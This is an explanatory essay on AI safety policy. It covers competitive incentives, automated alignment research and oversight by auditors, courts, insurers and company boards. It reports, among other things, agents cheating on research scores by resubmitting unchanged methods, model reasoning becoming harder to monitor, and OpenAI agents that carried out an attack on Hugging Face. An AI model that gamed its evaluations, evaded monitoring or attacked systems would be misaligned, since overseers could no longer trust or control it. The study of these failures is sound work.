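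It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective, however. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed this technique partly to help align AI. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Companies adopted the technique without any law requiring it, because it made their models easier to direct and their products better. But it also helped make chatbots worth selling, and the success of ChatGPT intensified the race between developers to build more powerful models.

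### Making care cheap

Research can also change the incentives in a race. In the earlier example of two companies competing for a prize worth 100, a careful company had only a 20% chance of beating a careless one. Suppose better methods make safe training almost as fast as unsafe training, raising this chance to 45%. The chance of disaster stays at 10% if one company is careless and 20% if both are.

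| | Rival takes care | Rival skips care |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 50 | 40.5 |
| Company skips care | 49.5 | 40 |
| Gain from skipping care | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If its rival takes care, a company can now expect 50 by taking care and 55% of 90, or 49.5, by skipping it. If its rival skips care, the company can expect 45% of 90, or 40.5, by taking care and 40 by skipping it. Each company therefore does better by taking care whatever its rival does, even without a penalty for carelessness or trust between them.

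A company can gain from being careful even if care makes it somewhat less likely to win. In the example, it does better by being careful if it wins more than about 44% of its races against a careless company. Researchers who want companies to use a safety method should therefore try to reduce the competitive disadvantage it creates, which they often call an "alignment tax", as well as the risk.

Partial progress wouldn't change what companies do by itself, but it would make a law easier to enforce. If research raised the careful company's chance to 35%, a company would still gain 8.5 by skipping care, down from 22. If an inspector catches one violation in ten, the fine needed to deter companies would fall from 220 to 85. A company is much more likely to be able to pay 85, so the threat is more credible.

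Some safety research could make carelessness more tempting. Suppose a technique halves the chance of disaster but does nothing to help a careful company keep up. A company that skips care against a careful rival could then expect 80% of 95, or 76, so it would gain 26 by skipping care instead of 22. The technique would still be worth having, because the chance of disaster when both companies skip care would fall from 20% to 10%. But companies would have less reason to take other precautions.

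Nobody knows these odds for real developers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% extra computing power. This is one of the few public figures for the resources a precaution requires, but we can't infer from it how much more likely a rival without such monitoring is to win.

### What a good method would leave unsolved

The calculation assumes that a cheap and effective method exists. A legislature can pass a law this year requiring companies to report accidents, but it can't require an alignment technique that nobody has invented. More money may help only slowly. When Yudkowsky wrote his chapter in 2006, he feared that a sudden flood of grants would lead scientists to relabel their existing projects, because few people were trained to work on the problem. Many more researchers work on alignment now.

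Even a safety method that is easy to use may not spread by itself. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design. US rules required belts in new cars from 1968, yet only about 14% of Americans in front seats wore them in 1983. By 1987, after many states had made wearing them compulsory, about 42% did. We should expect AI developers to be at least as reluctant to take precautions, because these can take much longer than fastening a belt and mostly protect other people, while a belt protects the person who wears it.

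Alignment also leaves open whose intentions an AI system should serve. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the military could use Anthropic's models for domestic mass surveillance. Better alignment would make a model follow the chosen policy more faithfully, but no experiment could show which policy should be chosen. Yudkowsky wanted something more ambitious than obedience, a "Friendly" AI that would be good for humanity. Someone would still have to decide what is good for humanity, and under his local strategy that would be a small, unelected group.

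Misuse would also remain. When a criminal asks for help with a cyberattack, a model that helps is doing what its user wants. Training models to refuse such requests reduces misuse, but not if the criminal can use a model with published weights and remove its refusals.

AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* objects more generally that making individual systems reliable doesn't stop developers and nations from racing each other. For example, two rival governments with perfectly obedient AI systems could each order them to design weapons faster than the other side. Better alignment would not stop that race, and might speed it up by making the systems more useful to generals.

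### Why MIRI turned to politics

MIRI once followed Yudkowsky's argument for technical work but has since largely given up on it. In 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's work as research, education and conferences. For most of the next decade, MIRI concentrated on mathematical research into how a highly capable AI could reason and keep its goals.

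In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that it would now put policy and communications ahead of research. His main reasons were that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that it had become more hopeful about politics because the release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in 2023. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

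MIRI now recommends a halt to frontier AI development. Under Yudkowsky's 2008 classification, this is a strategy that needs everyone's cooperation, a kind he considered impossible. But a halt may need fewer participants than he assumed. While frontier training still depends on large numbers of specialised chips, a handful of governments could block most attempts. A halt therefore looks more like a majority strategy, at least until better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

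Yudkowsky also foresaw part of the technical problem. He complained that the users of a neural network can't tell how it reaches its decisions. He feared that such techniques might become powerful enough to produce a dangerous AI but be useless for building a safe one. Researchers would then have to redo decades of work. Frontier models are neural networks, so people who think researchers can learn to align them have to reject that part of his argument.

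MIRI's change of mind is decent evidence that alignment is hard, because its researchers had strong reasons to hope their own approach would succeed. It is weaker evidence about other approaches. Most alignment researchers at AI companies run experiments on existing models, which is very different from MIRI's mathematical work. Someone could accept that MIRI's programme failed and still expect this experimental work to do better.

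### Can AI do the research?

AI now helps build its own successors, so safety research done at human speed may fall behind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models could help alignment researchers too. Some early results are encouraging. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an AI agent had reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias in language models with minimal human intervention.

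Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most detailed test so far, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten common faults in small open models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and saw the model's score before trying again. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate AI monitor checked their code before each run.

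The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. If a model answered honestly half the time, a method that closed 82% of the gap would raise this to 91%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined the results so that a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on even one test.

| Fault | What the model did wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
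|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Said things it had the information to know were false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Followed instructions hidden in material it was processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group affect its answer | 60% |
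| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it did not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better than the original model on a test the agents had never seen, as well as on the tests they had practised on. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the models trained with these methods did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

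Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The improvements the agents found took little training and caused no large measured loss in those areas. A small loss could have passed the check, and the models may have got worse at things nobody tested. Still, if frontier models could be improved with as little training and as little loss, developers would have much less reason to skip such training.

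Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea for every fault, after about six hours on average, and cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result for each fault was the best of about 150 attempts. The experiment shows that cheap trial and error can find good methods, but it doesn't show whether the agents have better ideas than people.

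In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's safety work, because the early version had already received some alignment training and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that model's score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures. Anthropic also employs two of the three researchers and makes both models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

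### When nobody can grade the answer

All of these agents had a score to improve, but researchers have no such score for many of the most important questions in alignment. For example, they may want to know whether a model that behaves well in every test is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They can't reliably score an agent's answer to that question, because they don't know the correct answer themselves.

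*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing technical safety research could produce safety assessments that are confident and wrong. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be those reviewers miss. The mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and some arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. Agents built from the same model and data may all make the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent scientists.

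Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They limit their claims to measurable faults and say their approach doesn't solve the problem of unknown and rare faults. They also expect slower progress on faults that appear only when an agent works for days. If five agents made a total of 150 attempts and each attempt took three days, the work would take 90 days, instead of the two days allowed in the study. Developers can often measure a gain in capability sooner than that, so automation might speed up dangerous technology more than protective technology, the opposite of what Bostrom recommended.

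A monitor that reviewed the agents' work afterwards also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The monitor may also have missed some cases, so 2.4% should be treated as a minimum.

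Researchers are trying to automate research on supervising AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles the problem of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The agents did better than human researchers. In experiments like this, people can compare the strong model's answers with ones they know to be right. They couldn't do that with a system more capable than any person, so the result is promising but doesn't show that people could supervise such a system.

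### Safeguards on today's models

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that attackers find it harder than before to get harmful answers from leading models, but still sometimes succeed. Because every known safeguard can fail, they favour using several together, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring how people use it.

Combining safeguards helps more when they fail independently. Suppose a system has five, and each misses 20% of dangerous requests. If their failures are unrelated, about one dangerous request in 3,000 will get past all five. If they all miss the same requests, one in five will. Safeguards built from the same AI model may miss many of the same requests, so a company that builds all of its safeguards this way may have less protection than it would with the same number of independent ones.

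Developers also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, since it can reveal a plan to deceive while there is still time to intervene. But OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. So a safeguard can become less reliable from one model to the next, and researchers have to test it again each time.

When a developer's monitoring of a model deteriorates, the developer can release the model anyway, retrain it, or hold it back until better monitoring exists. Retraining and waiting both take time that a rival could use to get ahead. Researchers can tell the developer how much the monitoring has deteriorated, but the developer's decision will also depend on what it expects its rivals to do and whether anyone can make it wait.

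## Can auditors, insurers, liability and company boards make safety promises hold?

Auditors, courts, insurers and boards can all deter companies from carelessness, but at the end of 2026 none of them reliably deterred frontier AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but the companies choose the evaluators and can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports. A court can make a company pay only as much as it owns, and some insurers exclude AI from their policies. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and took him back within five days. Fixing most of these weaknesses would require a statute, because companies have little reason to fix them on their own.

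### The company usually chooses and pays its auditor

An auditor can tell customers, directors or a regulator that a company has broken a promise, and any of them can then penalize the company. The auditor needs expertise, access to the evidence and freedom to publish bad news. It must also have nothing to lose by publishing. This is difficult when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor.

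Financial auditors have long had a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. It approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a body to inspect audit firms. It also made a company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

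An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more thorough reform. The state required certain polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial involving 473 plants. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the others they made these changes:

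- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when about 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

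Duflo and colleagues assigned plants at random, so the result can't be explained by cleaner plants volunteering, a problem that made the chemical industry's programme hard to study. But they introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant. Engineers can check a reading of chimney smoke by measuring it again, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether an AI model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

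### What evaluators can see inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to work mainly on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can study models during training and ask employees how they use the models.

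Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from the non-profit METR. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the terms of four of these arrangements, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

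| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
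| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Agreed models, training records and monitoring data; employees whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

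None of these terms lets an evaluator halt a training run or block a release. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and the committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report. The committee can stop a release, but Transluce can't require it to.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. That work may well make the models safer, but OpenAI still needs someone else to judge the result.

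### Did OpenAI keep its promise on access?

On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements give them less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees.

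Conversations with employees matter because an employee can point out a risk that an evaluator didn't know to look for. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who fears retaliation will probably say nothing.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. A company has good reasons to protect passwords, trade secrets and customers' data, but those reasons applied equally in September, when Altman made the promise.

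The dispute was still going on in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its willingness to say so is encouraging. OpenAI had agreed that it could, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the arrangement.

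Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged the narrower scope. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily inviting competent critics. He also thinks the agreements plausibly fulfil the Accord, which calls only for an independent assessment of whether controls work. OpenAI could therefore keep its written promise to the White House without keeping Altman's more ambitious one.

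### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR had already done a large assessment at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was highly uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

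METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the details could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

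This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from the public, but not from everyone. A second evaluator could examine the same files and publish only whether it agreed, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. Anthropic would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets, but readers would no longer have to rely on METR alone.

METR did contradict Anthropic on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Publishing this suggests that METR was not only trying to please Anthropic.

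METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though the companies supply computing power. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends. Even an unpaid evaluator may go easy on a company to get invited back if its work depends on access.

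Someone also has to pay the evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding this work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so a damaging report could hurt its sales. The money could train many evaluators, but it would be safer in a fund that neither company controlled.

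Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly objects that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from the accreditation she recommends.

### Audits in state law

Illinois legislators included outside audits of large frontier developers in SB 315. Compulsory audits prevent companies from opting out, but they don't guarantee honest reports. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and they were mostly worthless until the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. A company audited against its own safety framework could also pass by setting modest goals, as companies could with certification in the chemical industry.

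California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A certifier could not stop a release, but a developer that lost its certificate would also lose that defence, which might matter more to it than bad publicity.

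Certifiers might compete for developers' business by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The attorney general could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, but would first have to notice the leniency, and a serious accident might be the first sign of it.

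Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a board or a customer find out who had done an audit and whether anyone had complained about the auditor. It would not give auditors access to a developer's models or any power over their release.

None of these measures would assign auditors to companies as the Gujarat researchers did. A legislature could add this at little cost by having a public agency keep a list of qualified evaluators, choose one for each developer and collect the fee. Evaluators differ in which risks they can assess, so the agency would have to choose at random among those with the right skills.

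### What a lawsuit can deter

Courts can make a careless company pay the people it harms. A company that expects this has a reason to take care even if no inspector visits. These damages work like the fines in the earlier race example, where companies took care once the expected penalty exceeded 22.

Victims usually have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing email and steals a pensioner's savings. The pensioner would have to find out which model wrote the email, then show that its developer should have prevented this use and that the criminal would have failed without that model. The last step is especially hard when several similar models are available.

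The Hugging Face attack is a simpler case, because OpenAI has accepted that its agents carried it out. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that plaintiffs in a proposed class action accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. If courts accepted autonomy as a defence, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less.

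Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack. Warnings like these can help victims prove carelessness, since the company can't easily claim that nobody foresaw the danger. But they also give a company's lawyers a reason to discourage employees from writing down their concerns. Laws that protect whistleblowers reduce this problem, and requiring companies to keep safety records would too.

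Companies also find it hard to predict what a court will decide. In its share-sale prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says it is unclear which laws apply to harm done by chatbots. A company that can't estimate a penalty may take too little care or avoid making useful products. Clear legal duties would help it spend money on the precautions that matter.

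Even a perfectly predictable court could not deter the largest accidents. Suppose a company worth $50 billion can spend $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The precaution is worth its cost because it prevents $10 billion of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it saves money on average by taking the risk.

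The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If each $1 trillion disaster came after an average of 100 such accidents, extra damages of $10 billion per accident would charge companies for the full risk while they could still pay. But a judge would have to estimate how close each accident came to being a disaster, which is far more speculative than adding up a victim's losses, and companies would dispute every estimate.

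### Why insurers are wary

Insurers can charge careless companies more before an accident happens. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If better safeguards halved the risk, the insurer could charge $5 million less, so safeguards that cost $3 million a year would pay for themselves. Insurance costs may have given the owners of nuclear plants a similar incentive.

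Insurers need records of past accidents to set such prices, and few exist for frontier AI. They also fear that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. An insurer with 100 clients can pay for one client's accident out of the others' premiums, but it cannot if all 100 have accidents on the same day.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities linked to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses since January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers can choose whether to use the clauses, so a business has to read its own policy to find out whether it is covered.

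Other insurers sell policies made for AI. The start-up AIUC insures AI agents and has written a standard for them. Desai reports that AIUC and the main American accountants' association now combine certification under this standard with an established security audit, and that the agents face new tests every quarter. Linking price to inspection in this way could improve behaviour. But the scheme is designed for businesses that deploy agents, whose losses are much easier to insure than an accident during the training of a frontier model.

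The Financial Times also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53.

A government could require frontier developers to carry insurance, as it does for drivers. Victims would be more likely to be compensated, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that did not allow inspections. But an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it might have to pay for. If a policy capped payouts at $1 billion, the insurer would gain nothing by preventing a $1 billion accident from becoming a $1 trillion one.

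### OpenAI's board and the limits of formal power

Directors can act sooner than courts or insurers because they can dismiss an executive or delay a product before anyone gets hurt. To do so, they need accurate information from inside the company and enough support to withstand the reaction. OpenAI's directors lacked that support when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

OpenAI was unusual in that a non-profit board controlled the business and had no duty to maximise profit. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

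The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put in doubt. They may also have sincerely thought the board was wrong, particularly since it hardly explained itself. A law firm's later review found that the board had acted within its authority, and that it dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The crisis is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react if directors blocked a dangerous model and showed them the test results.

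When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the directors must put the foundation's mission ahead of shareholders' interests when deciding on safety. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring. Without the attorneys general, the foundation might have kept less control.

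The committee's power to delay a model is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A delay of a few weeks harms staff and investors much less than a change of leader, so they have less reason to revolt. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so stopping a risky plan that the company's directors had approved would have required many of them to reverse their own decision.

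### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives power to outsiders through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company. Anthropic designed the trust so that the trustees would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of the board. Investors who want to weaken a safety policy can't simply vote those directors out.

The trustees can therefore choose directors who care about safety, but they don't run the company. Those directors depend on executives for much of their information, as OpenAI's directors did. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this rule in case the arrangement worked badly, but it also means the trustees could lose their power in the kind of dispute Anthropic created the Trust for, if enough investors united against them.

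No publicly known conflict has tested the Trust. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped part of its commitment to pause, outsiders could not tell whether the trustees had agreed, objected or had little influence. The trustees would be easier to hold to account if they had to publish their opinion of each major change to the safety framework. Embedded evaluators could also report directly to the trustees, who would then not have to rely on the executives they are supposed to oversee.

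### Too few evaluators

No agency licenses AI evaluators, so nobody knows how many qualified ones exist. The announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI name only six organisations that have already agreed to do this work: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business. METR works for both companies. The four other signatories of the Accord also have to hire an auditor by the end of December.

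The teams are small. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, so even one evaluator for every 50 would take 100 people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents.

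AI can help auditors review material, but not yet reliably. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Evaluators also shouldn't rely too much on models made by the company they are evaluating, since those models may have the faults the evaluators are looking for.

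A statute could provide both the money and the independence, as bank supervision suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, stations examiners inside the largest American banks and pays for them mainly with fees it charges the banks. A bank can't choose its examiner, refuse access to its records or edit the findings. A similar agency for AI could train evaluators, assign them to developers and keep sending them after public attention faded.

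Such an agency would also need to be willing to use its powers. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix them.
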